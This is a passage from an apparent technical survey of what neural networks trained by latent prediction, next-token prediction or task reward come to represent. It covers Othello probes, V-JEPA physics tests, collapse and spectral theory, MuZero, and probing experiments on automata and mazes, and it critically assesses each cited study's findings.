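To test how general this representation is, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained single networks on two games with different rules. Directions fitted to ordinary Othello could edit the network's representation of the board in the other game almost as effectively as directions fitted to that game. In another pair, the rules were identical but one game used scrambled names for the squares. The network learned the same board structure under both sets of names. The two sets of board directions had a similarity of only 0.03 before a rotation and 0.98 after it, compared with 0.68 for randomised directions.

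In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) extended the probes from boards to rules. Their linear probes distinguished legal moves from illegal ones, and also told apart three kinds of illegal move, which were moves onto occupied squares, moves that trap no discs and moves made out of turn. They did not test whether the network uses these distinctions. They also describe earlier work by Vafa and colleagues, in which a version of the network trained on championship games could accept a move after one sequence and reject it after another that led to the same board. A good score on the training objective therefore does not guarantee that a network represents the board consistently.

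### Objects and intuitive physics in video

Belief states, street intersections and Othello boards are all variables that generated the training data. The networks recovered them without labels because later observations depend on them, whereas keeping a feature that affects nothing the network must predict would not improve its predictions. However, researchers looked for variables they already knew were there, and different hidden mechanisms can generate identical sequences, in which case prediction cannot distinguish them. Video of the everyday world is a harder test because nobody can write down its complete generating process, though that process certainly includes objects that continue to exist when out of sight.

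*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) studies V-JEPA, which learns by predicting the representations of masked regions of video. The paper borrows a method from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations. The network processes two nearly identical videos, one of which is impossible. In one pair, a ball rolls behind a screen, and in the impossible video it never reappears. The paper measures surprise as the distance between the representation the network predicts and the one it computes from the actual frames. The network is correct if the impossible video produces more surprise, so chance accuracy is 50%.

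V-JEPA scored 98% on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only marginally better than untrained networks, as did two multimodal language models from 2024, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the training objective, because VideoMAEv2 was trained on different data and the language models were given a different test, in which they had to say which video was impossible. The reported results for every method are from the context length that gave the best score.

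The gains were uneven. A smaller V-JEPA scored 86% on object permanence in IntPhys, against 51% for untrained networks, but showed no significant gain on solidity or collisions in GRASP. Garrido and colleagues suggest that interactions between objects may be too rare in the training videos. The kind of video mattered more than the amount. A network trained on just 128 hours of tutorials exceeded 70% accuracy, while one trained on short clips of hand movements scored near chance.

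In three simulated control environments, *LeWorldModel* (2026) found that its network's surprise rose when an object suddenly jumped to another place. But *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) points out that averaging surprise over large regions or long periods can hide whether it comes from an event like this or from something else in the scene.

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested this with videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. The ball stopped at platform height in half of the videos and fell through in the other half. Stopping is possible only on the platform and falling through only at the opening, yet V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA, had a higher average error for stopping in both settings. Its error depended on the ball's path, not on whether that path was possible.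 The representation still contained some physical information. On the harder benchmark IntPhys2, a linear probe distinguished possible from impossible events with 57.9% accuracy, against 49.2% for a pixel-reconstruction network.

In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) measured more directly what V-JEPA 2 retains about a hidden object. They rendered pairs of scenes that were identical except inside a hidden region, where a ball either continued to exist or vanished. They then checked which version the network's prediction for that region resembled more. In the main test, the prediction from ViT-H, one of three network sizes tested, was closer to the version with the ball in 92% of scenes just after a moving ball disappeared from view, but in none about a quarter of a second later. A trace of the moving ball remained, but it was too weak to change which version the prediction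 resembled more. When the ball was stationary, the prediction was closer to the version with the ball in 41% of scenes on average.

The encoder captured the relevant information, but the predictor made little use of it. When the encoder was given the whole clip, a linear probe could detect the ball's presence perfectly, and could still identify what was inside a closed box from the box's own representation. The reason may be that V-JEPA's training masks hide a patch of the image but leave its surroundings visible, so the network can often fill the gap using what is visible at the same moment, without any memory of earlier frames.

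After 3,000 further training steps on synthetic scenes with containers, the predictor favoured the ball's presence inside a moving box in every test scene, up from 5% or less. Its IntPhys score also rose from 84.2% to 93.3%, but training on scenes in which nothing moved raised it to 93.8%, so a high score on that benchmark is poor evidence of object permanence. Models trained without latent prediction also lost track of hidden balls. VideoMAE, which reconstructs pixels, retained almost no information about a hidden ball. Cosmos, which predicts the next video token, retained information about a ball in a stationary box for over two seconds but lost it when the box moved.

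## What does prediction leave out?

In latent prediction, the encoder produces both the predictor's input and the target that the predictor has to match. Training can therefore lower the error either by improving the predictions or by making the targets easier to predict. Pixel prediction offers only the first option, because the next image is fixed. The usual loss is

L = E‖P(φ(xₜ)) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

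where φ is the encoder, P is the predictor, xₜ and xₜ₊₁ are successive observations, and ‖·‖² is the squared distance.

### Why encoders do not always collapse

An encoder that gives every input the same representation brings this loss to zero, which researchers call collapse. Collapse can also be partial. With a linear predictor, halving every number in the representation cuts the loss to a quarter without making the predictions more informative. *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko, 2026) reports this effect in a reconstruction network with an added latent-prediction term. The encoder shrank its representation, which lowered the prediction error and left the reconstructions intact. The numbers in a representation can also become copies of one another, so a hundred of them carry no more information than one.

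Many latent predictors avoid collapse even though nothing in the loss forbids it. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo et al., 2022) traces this to two details of training. The algorithm treats the target φ(xₜ₊₁) as fixed when it computes the gradient, so it never adjusts the encoder to make the target easier to predict. The predictor also learns faster than the encoder, so it stays close to optimal for the current representation.

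The proof covers linear encoders and predictors. The best linear predictor leaves an error that is uncorrelated with every feature in the representation, since any remaining correlation could be used to improve the prediction. The encoder's gradient depends on how the error correlates with the input, so it has no component along the existing features. Without such a component, training can't shrink a feature or turn it towards another, so the features' lengths and the angles between them stay constant. Training can only rotate the whole set.

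The proof assumes infinitely small training steps and a perfect predictor. Tang and colleagues also ran the procedure with finite steps on 100 randomly generated worlds, starting with two features at right angles. The features stayed nearly at right angles unless the gradient could flow through the target or noise corrupted the predictor. In either of those cases, they began to line up.

### Which features come first

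An encoder that doesn't collapse may still lack room for everything. The spectral results describe which features it keeps, using the eigenvectors of the world's transition matrix, the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. A feature f assigns a number to every state. It is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ if its expected next value is λ times its present value:

E[f(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ] = λ f(sₜ)

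A feature with λ near 1 changes slowly, and one with λ near −1 reliably flips at each step. Both are highly predictable. If λ is 0, the present value does not help predict the next one.

Tang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, training never decreases a quantity that equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues when the features are eigenvectors. An encoder with k dimensions maximises this quantity by keeping the k features whose eigenvalues are furthest from zero. *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, which analyses deep linear networks, finds a related bias towards features with high regression coefficients.

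The sixteen-state world meets these assumptions about the environment. If +1 stands for food on the left and −1 for food on the right, the expected next value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the present one, so λ = 0.8. The weather also has λ = 0.8, and the product of the two features has λ = 0.64. A feature that is the same in every state has λ = 1, and any feature involving the flicker or the predator has λ = 0. An encoder with four dimensions would therefore keep the constant feature, food side, weather and the product of food side and weather, which together separate exactly the four classes that next-frame prediction requires. A fifth dimension would add nothing to the sum, so training would not push the encoder to use it for the predator.

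The assumptions are strong. The features must start at right angles to each other and equal in length, and training must visit all states equally often. The transitions must also be symmetric, meaning that a move from one state to another is as likely as the reverse. Transitions are not symmetric in a world where cups break or animals die, and training can then decrease the quantity instead of increasing it. Even with symmetry, an encoder may not reach the best set of features. In one two-state example, an encoder with a single feature started near the lower-ranked eigenvector and converged to a mixture of both eigenvectors.

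### What changes when the predictor knows the action

Tang's analysis averages over the agent's actions, while many practical systems give the action to the predictor. *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that giving the predictor the action changes the ranking. Suppose a world contains a lamp and a door. One action leaves the lamp as it is and the other switches it on or off. Each works 95% of the time, so the lamp's eigenvalue is +0.9 under the first action and −0.9 under the second. The door stays as it is 75% of the time under either action, so its eigenvalue is 0.5 for both.

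| Feature | First action | Second action | Square of the mean | Mean of the squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | +0.9 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Door | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without the action, the encoder ranks features by the square of their mean eigenvalue. If it has room for one feature besides the constant, it keeps the door, because under random actions the lamp's next state is a coin flip. With the action, it ranks them by the mean of the squares and keeps the lamp. The two rankings differ by a variance:

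mean of λₐ² = (mean of λₐ)² + variance of λₐ across actions

Conditioning on actions gives extra weight to features that respond differently to different actions, but not to exogenous features, which the agent cannot change.

This result also assumes that the agent chooses all actions equally often, that transitions are symmetric under each action separately, and that all actions share the same eigenvectors. Khetarpal and colleagues say their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice and offer the variance relation as an intuition. In their experiments with deep networks in small gridworlds and classic control tasks, the action-conditioned version performed better overall.

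### A preference for slow backgrounds

A feature that never changes is perfectly predictable, whether or not it matters. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) gave an early demonstration of the problem, using videos of a single dot moving over a noisy background. Two kinds of JEPA received the dot's movements as actions. One used a penalty called VICReg, which discourages low variance in each dimension and correlation between dimensions. After training, the researchers tested whether a linear probe could recover the dot's position.

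When the background changed at every frame, the JEPAs performed as well as reconstruction or better. When the background stayed fixed within each video but differed between videos, the JEPAs failed to locate the moving dot, while reconstruction still located it at all but the highest noise levels. An encoder can reduce the VICReg loss to zero by copying this fixed background noise. The copied values stay constant during a video, so the prediction error is zero. They vary between videos and are independent of one another, so the variance and correlation penalties are also zero. Adding a second, stationary dot instead of noise caused a similar failure.

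Discarding hard-to-predict detail can also help. Potapov and colleagues built a linear world in which 20 observed numbers mix four signal variables with four distractors. As they made the distractors stronger, a JEPA with four dimensions kept the signal, while a reconstruction network of the same size lost it. Part of that failure came from the size of the network's representation, because it used its four dimensions for the stronger distractors. When the researchers applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, components five through eight held the signal better than the JEPA did at high noise.

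### Features that matter but cannot be predicted

Distractor experiments test whether an encoder drops information the agent doesn't need, and Pendharkar's experiment with the unpredictable bit also tested whether it keeps information the agent does need. A 3×3 patch in the corner of a 12×12 image displayed the bit over a background that moved in a predictable pattern. In the full study's two-by-two design, the bit was either controllable, meaning the agent's action toggled it, or exogenous, and either relevant or irrelevant to the reward. By default, the exogenous bit was set by a fair coin flip at every step.

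The study compared six objectives using identical encoders: reconstruction, plain JEPA, JEPA with the action as an input, two variants that use the agent's actions as a training signal (controllability-based JEPA and inverse dynamics), and JEPA with reward labels. The table gives the accuracy of a linear probe for the bit. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Objective | Controllable, relevant | Controllable, irrelevant | Exogenous, irrelevant | Exogenous, relevant |
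|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Plain JEPA | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Action-conditioned JEPA | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Controllability-based JEPA | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Inverse dynamics, informative actions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| JEPA with reward labels | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

Only reward labels made the encoder keep both relevant bits and drop both irrelevant ones. Inverse dynamics kept the exogenous relevant bit in this comparison because the agent usually took the correct action, which revealed the bit. When the agent acted randomly, accuracy on that bit fell to 0.52. The 0.67 for controllability-based JEPA is an average over three runs. One run reached 1.00 and the other two stayed near chance.

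The encoders that dropped the exogenous relevant bit still used about 40 effective dimensions, so they hadn't collapsed. They had encoded the background and omitted the patch. Enlarging the representation barely helped, which suggests that it wasn't too small. In a second environment, making the bit predictable raised accuracy from 0.61 when the bit was random to 1.00 when it never changed, although its relevance to the reward was the same.

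However, predictable features were not always kept. Given the action, a toggled bit is perfectly predictable from its present value, and Khetarpal's ranking would put it at the top. Action-conditioned JEPA still dropped it, possibly because the moving background supplied many other equally predictable features, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

Labelling 2% of transitions with their rewards raised the probe's accuracy on the exogenous relevant bit to 0.77. Pendharkar counts a bit as retained if accuracy is above 0.75, although a probe with 0.77 accuracy is still wrong 23% of the time. A later section covers methods that combine prediction with reward.

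The experiment shows that this failure can happen, but not how often. The worlds are small and synthetic, and the bit is an extreme case because its eigenvalue is zero. A real threat that persisted with probability 0.9 would have an eigenvalue of 0.8. The study also measured representations without training agents to act on them, and it used no large pretrained models or natural video.

### Does prediction favour the environment over the system?

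Liu (2026), in *The Predictive-Causal Gap*, makes a much broader claim: that predictive training systematically represents a system's environment instead of the system itself, and that more capacity cannot fix this. The proof relies on an example with two variables, a system s and an environment e:

sₜ₊₁ = 0.05sₜ − 0.90eₜ + noise (variance 0.05)
eₜ₊₁ = 0.98eₜ + noise (variance 0.10)

The encoder reduces both to one number, y = s cos θ + e sin θ, and predicts the next y from the present one. Its loss is

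R = Var(y) × (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between successive values of y, so ρ² is the share of the variance that the encoder can predict. The loss can fall because y becomes more predictable or simply because y varies less. Recomputing the example shows which of these happens:

| What the encoder keeps | Variance | Predictable share (ρ²) | Loss | Share of the system's variance it explains |
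|---|---|---|---|---|
| System only | 2.31 | 0.92 | 0.174 | 1.00 |
| Environment only | 2.53 | 0.96 | 0.100 | 0.94 |
| Mixture with the lowest loss (θ = 43.7°) | 0.074 | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.02 |
| Most predictable mixture | 4.44 | 0.97 | 0.117 | 0.97 |

The system and the environment have a correlation of −0.97, so adding them in nearly equal parts cancels most of their variation. The encoder with the lowest loss does this, and its output is almost pure noise that tracks neither variable. Liu's supplement notes that this combination is also the direction of smallest variance, but interprets this as evidence that prediction and compression share a bias towards the environment. A simpler explanation is that the error is not scaled by the output's variance, so the encoder can lower it by shrinking the output. Practical methods are designed to prevent this partial collapse.

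The example also contradicts part of the theorem it is meant to prove. The theorem in the main text says that the best encoder gives the environment more weight than the system. In the example, the best encoder is 43.7 degrees from the system axis, which gives the system a weight of 0.72 and the environment 0.69. The formal version in the supplement requires only that the best encoder differ from the pure system encoder, and the example meets that requirement.

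Dividing the loss by the variance removes the reward for shrinkage. The environment is then slightly more predictable than the system, and the most predictable mixture of the two gives the environment more weight. But that mixture explains 97% of the system's variance, so a probe could easily recover the system from it. An encoder can be more sensitive to the environment and still track the system, because the environment drives the system.

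Liu also trained small neural networks on 539 versions of this problem. The networks' error was 99.3% below that of the best linear encoder, and on average 49% of their sensitivity was to the system. The linear encoders had a fixed length, but Liu describes no such constraint on the networks, so shrinkage could explain much of their lower error.

A separate experiment avoids this problem because its targets are observed values. Recurrent networks received input from a nonlinear oscillator and the environment that drove it. Some were trained to predict both, and others only the oscillator. Liu classed a network as dominated by the environment if the strongest correlation between any of its units and the environment exceeded the strongest correlation between any unit and the oscillator. This happened in 55% of the networks that predicted both and 24% of those that predicted only the oscillator.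 The differences between the two correlations were tiny, though. When the environment's correlation had to be at least 5% stronger, only 1 of the 51 networks that predicted both met the criterion, and none of the 49 that predicted only the oscillator did.

When the environment later became noisier, the median error of the networks that predicted both outputs rose by a factor of 1.82, while the error of the others did not change. Liu treats this as the more robust result. But the first group also had to predict the noisier environment. If the test error covers both outputs, as the training loss does, even a perfect predictor's error would rise by a factor of 1.92 at the stated noise levels. The rise is therefore poor evidence of a defective representation.

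### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A model can also predict accurately without representing the law that produced its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in planetary positions in systems it had not seen.

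To find out whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, they used what they call an inductive bias probe. They fine-tuned the network on many small datasets whose labels depended only on the true state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities), then examined how it generalized from each one to new inputs. A network that relied on the Newtonian state should give similar answers for similar states, but this one often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

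The researchers also fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force and used symbolic regression, an automated search for formulas, to summarise its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When the researchers gave a simple model the true state, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

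The training objective may not have required the network to represent the force. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so positions alone reveal little about the mass. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by supplying two force values from each test system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each visibly moves the other, and still recovered a wrong law.

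Results from the same method qualify the evidence from Othello. After fine-tuning, the transformer scored 0.46 at telling apart boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 at telling apart boards with different legal moves, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Next-move training requires only the distinctions that affect present or future moves, and the network generalised as if legal moves mattered more than the board itself. Pretraining still taught it something useful about the board, since it raised accuracy from 75% to 96% when the new task was to say which colour had more discs.

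*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), a reply to the original study, attributes the orbit result to design choices. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and began with an unrelated random vector for each bin, so it had to learn which positions were close together. After training, a linear probe on these vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and the local geometry remained scrambled. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the inputs during training to stop errors from building up.

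The amount of history then determined what the network represented. With 100 past positions, probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two positions, they recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The network can predict the next position either by continuing a fitted ellipse, as Kepler might have done, or by calculating it from the force, as Newton would. The longer history gave more accurate predictions but a poorer representation of the force.

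The reply does not overturn the original result, because its test was easier. It used a single planet and a sun of fixed mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position, which the network received directly. It also relied on linear probes, so it did not test whether the network would use the force to learn a new task.

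## What does training on task reward make an agent represent?

A reward-trained network keeps a feature if the feature helps it estimate value or choose actions, whether or not the feature is predictable. Reward can therefore preserve the unpredictable bit that JEPA training lost in Pendharkar's experiment. In the sixteen-state world, it can also let a network drop the weather, which a next-frame predictor has to keep.

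### How reward reaches the encoder

One route runs through the value estimate. The network estimates how much reward will follow an action, and training corrects the estimate when it turns out to be wrong. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, give the update for Q-learning:

θ ← θ + αδ ∇Q(h, a), where δ = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(h′, a′) − Q(h, a)

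Here h is the history of observations and actions, h′ is the history one step later, θ is the network's weights and α is a small step size. The error δ is a single number, which the gradient ∇Q distributes over the weights according to how strongly each one affects the estimate. An encoder weight that doesn't affect the estimate therefore receives no correction.

Reward also shapes the encoder through the policy. A policy-gradient algorithm changes the weights in proportion to A∇log π(a | h), where π(a | h) is the probability of the chosen action and the advantage A is how much better the action turned out than expected. This update changes an encoder weight only if that weight affects the action probabilities. When the policy and the value estimate share an encoder, as they often do in PPO, the encoder receives updates from both.

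Suppose an agent collecting food in the sixteen-state world starts out valuing a move left more in sunshine than in rain. The weather doesn't affect how much food it gets, so its errors differ between sunny and rainy steps, and training removes the difference from its estimates. After that, the errors no longer depend on the weather on average. The encoder may still contain some information about the weather, but the reward creates no pressure to strengthen or erase it.

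### Hidden variables in recurrent networks

Lambrechts and colleagues studied what happens to relevant and irrelevant information when the agent can't see the full state. In their T-Maze, the agent learns at the start which way the treasure is, walks down a long corridor, and must turn toward it at the end. They trained recurrent networks to estimate action values and measured the mutual information between each network's activity and the ideal belief state.

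This information and the agents' returns rose together during training. In a corridor of length 50, the information could reach at most log₂ 102 ≈ 6.67 bits, because the maze has 102 non-terminal states and an optimal agent visits them equally often. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and no network with less than 5 bits achieved the maximum return. Remembering which way to turn takes only one bit, but a network that estimates action values also has to track its position, because discounting makes those values depend on the distance to the treasure too.

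The researchers then added variables that drifted at random and had nothing to do with the treasure, and gave the agent noisy observations of them. Information about the relevant variables rose during training and information about the irrelevant ones fell, and both trends continued long after the agent had begun to act optimally. With four irrelevant variables, though, the network still carried more information about them than about the maze, because they varied much more. The form of the update doesn't explain why information about the irrelevant variables fell. That information may have added noise to the value estimates, which training then suppressed.

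A network can also estimate value without forming a full belief state. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) simulated experiments in which mice smelled an odour and received a drink 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. The networks only estimated future reward and took no actions. In one version, 10% of trials ended without a drink, so the longer the wait, the less likely it was that a drink was still coming. The ideal belief state had 25 numbers, one for each hidden state.

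In networks with 50 units, a linear readout explained 67% of the variance in the ideal beliefs after training, compared with 41% before. Networks with two units also learned to estimate value accurately, but their activity resembled the ideal beliefs much less. The objective therefore didn't require a belief state, although larger networks tended to form something like one.

Some untrained networks complicate this result because, with suitably scaled random connections, they supported good estimates of both value and belief when only a linear readout was trained. Timing distinguished trained from untrained networks more reliably. A drink could arrive up to 14 time steps after an odour, while the wait after a drink lasted at least 10 steps, so an ideal belief takes longer to settle after an odour than after a drink. Every trained network showed this difference, unlike the untrained ones.

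### Maps in the memory of blind agents

The hidden variable can also be the layout of a building. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent agents to reach a given point in virtual copies of real houses. The agents could sense only their position and heading relative to the start. They received reward for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it, and nothing in the training or the architecture referred to maps.

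In unfamiliar houses, the agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes, mostly by following walls. They had no collision sensor, but a linear probe on their memory predicted with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision. An agent can infer a collision when it tries to move forward and its position changes less than usual.

Wijmans and colleagues tested whether the memory held more than recent bumps. They copied an agent's final memory into a second agent, trained to use such memories, and sent the second agent on the same journey. The second agent scored 85% for path efficiency, compared with 62.9% for the first. Part of that gain came from the second agent's own training, so the fairer comparison is with second agents that received an empty memory or one from an untrained network. These scored 13 points lower than those with a trained agent's memory. The transplanted memory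 helped just as much on the return journey, which suggests that it held information about the layout and not only a list of turns.

A separate decoder could also draw floor plans from the agent's memory. Their overlap with the true plans (shared area divided by the total area covered by either) averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for an untrained network's memory. The memory was selective, in that decoders were worse at recovering the agent's past positions on detours that looped back on themselves, which are of little use for reaching the goal.

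The researchers found no conclusive evidence of such maps in agents with a depth camera, and they suggest that sight makes simpler solutions available. If so, reward leads an agent to remember a layout only when it can't get the information it needs by looking.

### What MuZero's model predicts

MuZero learns to play board games and Atari games by planning with a model that it also learns. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) defines the model with three functions:

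s⁰ = h(observations so far)
rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)
pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

One function encodes the observations as an internal state. A second takes that state and an imagined action, and predicts the reward and the next internal state. A third predicts a policy and a value from each internal state. Training compares the predicted rewards, policies and values with targets from real play and search. It never compares an internal state with the next observation, so the model can omit anything that doesn't affect those three predictions. Ideally, the model would be value equivalent to the real game, meaning that the same actions from the same starting point would earn the same total reward in both.

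*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared the total reward that MuZero's learned model predicted for a sequence of actions with the true total, in two control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and in the Atari game Breakout. The predictions were accurate over a step or two, but the errors grew with the horizon, even under the policy that produced the training data. The errors were larger still for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, a model from early in training also gave inaccurate estimates for the better policies that the same agent learned later.

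This limits how far planning can improve the policy. He and colleagues replaced MuZero's learned value estimates with random simulated play, so that the search depended on the model. Without guidance from the learned policy, the search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With guidance, it improved on the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout. In Cart Pole, the researchers confirmed that guidance steered the search towards actions for which the model made smaller errors. The complete MuZero gained substantially from planning in all three tasks, but its learned value estimates may account for much of that gain.

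### Why equally good agents can have different representations

The route by which reward reaches the encoder also affects how the representation is organised. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, distinguish two ways in which states can be alike. A maze of four squares, with the goal at the top right, illustrates both:

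| Square | Steps to the goal | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 2 | up or right |
| Top left | 1 | right |
| Bottom right | 1 | up |

Reflecting the maze across its diagonal swaps the top-left and bottom-right squares. If "up" also swaps with "right", and "down" with "left", every move has the same result and reward as before. The two squares therefore have an MDP symmetry, which means they have the same value, although their best actions differ. MDP stands for Markov decision process, the formal description of an environment's states, actions and rewards. Policy symmetry groups states in which the agent chooses the same action. If the agent goes right from the bottom-left square, that square has a policy symmetry with the top-left square, even though it is twice as far from the goal.

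Halvagal and colleagues trained two agents, one with DQN (a deep-network version of Q-learning) and one with PPO, on images of a maze with six successive two-way choices. The agents' networks were identical apart from the output layers, and both agents solved the maze. In the DQN agent, states related by an MDP symmetry had similar representations, while states that only shared a best action did not. The PPO agent showed the opposite pattern. Only 5% of the pairs that shared a best action also had an MDP symmetry, so overlap between the two groupings can't explain the PPO result.

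DQN learns from stored experience and PPO from its current behaviour, so the data could have caused the difference. To check, the researchers trained a third algorithm, SARSA, which estimates values like DQN but learns from current behaviour like PPO. In a smaller version of the maze, its representations followed the DQN pattern, which suggests that the objective caused the difference. PPO's encoder was also trained to estimate values, but training the policy evidently had more influence on it.

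Similar representations can still differ in important ways. In the four-square maze, DQN must assign "up" different values in the top-left and bottom-right squares, so it can't represent the two squares identically. The study measured which similarities were strongest, so a weak similarity doesn't mean the network lacks the corresponding information.

The same contrast appeared more weakly in Cart Pole, and more weakly still in the Atari game Pong. When the researchers moved agents between three Atari games, earlier training generally helped DQN more than PPO. They averaged only three runs and did not test whether the symmetries caused the advantage.

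### When reward fails to teach the hidden state

A reward can depend on a hidden state that the agent never learns. Allchin measured how often this happens, using automata whose best possible score can be calculated exactly. Let V(q, n) be the best achievable chance of success from state q with n symbols left. With none left, it is 1 in an accepting state and 0 elsewhere. Otherwise,

V(q, n) = p · maxₐ V(qₐ, n − 1) + (1 − p) · meanₐ V(qₐ, n − 1)

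where p is the probability that the agent controls the next symbol and qₐ is the state that symbol a leads to.

In the even-or-odd task with p = 0.5, the agent controls the last symbol half the time and can then guarantee success. When it doesn't control the last symbol, it succeeds by luck half the time. The best achievable success rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Random play succeeds half the time, so its score relative to the optimum is 0.5 / 0.75 ≈ 0.67. An agent with that score has gained nothing from training. In a second task, the string has to form a binary number divisible by three, and random play scores 0.48.

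Allchin trained recurrent networks on both tasks with PPO and with A2C, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm. Training credited the final reward either equally to every step or less to earlier steps (discounted). The table gives averages over five runs. "Probe gain" is the probe's accuracy minus the majority baseline.

| Training | Even-or-odd: score | Even-or-odd: probe gain | Divisible by three: score | Divisible by three: probe gain |
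|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, equal credit | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| A2C, discounted credit | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| PPO, equal credit | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| PPO, discounted credit | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

With equal credit, A2C learned almost nothing about either state, while PPO learned a good deal about the second. For comparison, networks that also received the true state as a training label reached probe gains of 0.28 and 0.36. Results varied widely between runs, particularly with discounted credit on divisibility by three. Five times as much training raised A2C's score on divisibility by three from 0.51 to 0.95 and its probe gain from 0.02 to 0.34. On the even-or-odd task, A2C still did no better than random play.

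The even-or-odd task may be hard because a single random symbol late in the string makes an even or odd total equally likely, whatever the agent did earlier. Early choices therefore receive almost no useful credit. Only the last choice can secure the reward, and to make it correctly the agent must have kept count from the beginning. Allchin treats this lack of credit as a possible explanation, since the supporting proof assumes that the agent's later actions ignore the symbols in between.

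This task belongs to the class of permutation automata, in which no symbol takes two different states to the same next state. Two different states therefore stay different whatever symbols follow, so the agent has to keep track of the whole string. An automaton that accepts exactly the strings that end in 0 is not in this class, because the latest symbol alone determines its state.

Allchin generated 153 new automata and trained five PPO agents on each. Networks trained directly on the hidden states could represent them, so limited capacity did not explain the agents' failures to do so. An automaton failed the state probe if average recovery was below 0.5, and reward counted as high if it was at least 0.85 of the optimum.

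| Type of automaton | Total | Failed the state probe | State recovered, reward not high | State recovered, high reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 103 | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| Other | 50 | 20 | 13 | 17 |

A nonlinear probe confirmed 103 of the 106 failures. The agents might also have failed the probe because they didn't need to distinguish every state. Allchin tested this by merging states that had the same optimal value and the same best actions at every remaining length, but rescoring the agents changed none of the classifications.

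The probe recovered the state for 26 of the 28 automata on which agents earned high reward. The other two were among 106 failures, and in most of the remaining 104 the agents had learned neither the state nor the task. The two exceptions still matter, because an agent that succeeds through a shortcut may pursue the wrong goal when conditions change. Such cases may also be more common in other settings, since these automata had only three to seven states and Allchin had excluded those on which random play came close to the optimum.

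### Predicting rewards instead of maximising them

Even when an agent learns everything its task requires, that may be too little for the next task. The 3×3 grid in which moving right is always best illustrates this. Lehnert, Littman and Frank (2020), in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning*, call its single class of states reward-maximising and its three column classes reward-predictive. A representation φ is reward-predictive if, for every starting state and sequence of actions,

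E[r₁, …, rₜ | s, a₁, …, aₜ] = E[r₁, …, rₜ | φ(s), a₁, …, aₜ]

From the left column, moving right twice gives rewards of 0 and then 1. From the middle column, the first move right gives 1. A representation with one class can record that moving right gives a reward of 1 a third of the time, but it can't predict when.

Lehnert and colleagues evaluated all 21,147 ways of grouping nine states. On one task, they selected the 5% that led to the most reward and the 5% that predicted reward sequences most accurately. They then used both sets to plan in tasks with different rewards and transitions. The groupings selected for prediction led to more reward on average.

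In another experiment, an agent faced 20 tasks built from two hidden groupings. It needed only those two groupings to perform optimally with the reward-predictive criterion, compared with at least four or five with the reward-maximising criterion. This advantage depends on the tasks having a common structure. In grids where the walls and goals moved, nearly every square mattered, and the advantage shrank when the researchers allowed only three classes. They selected the groupings by exhaustive search, so these experiments show what would transfer but not what a neural network would learn.

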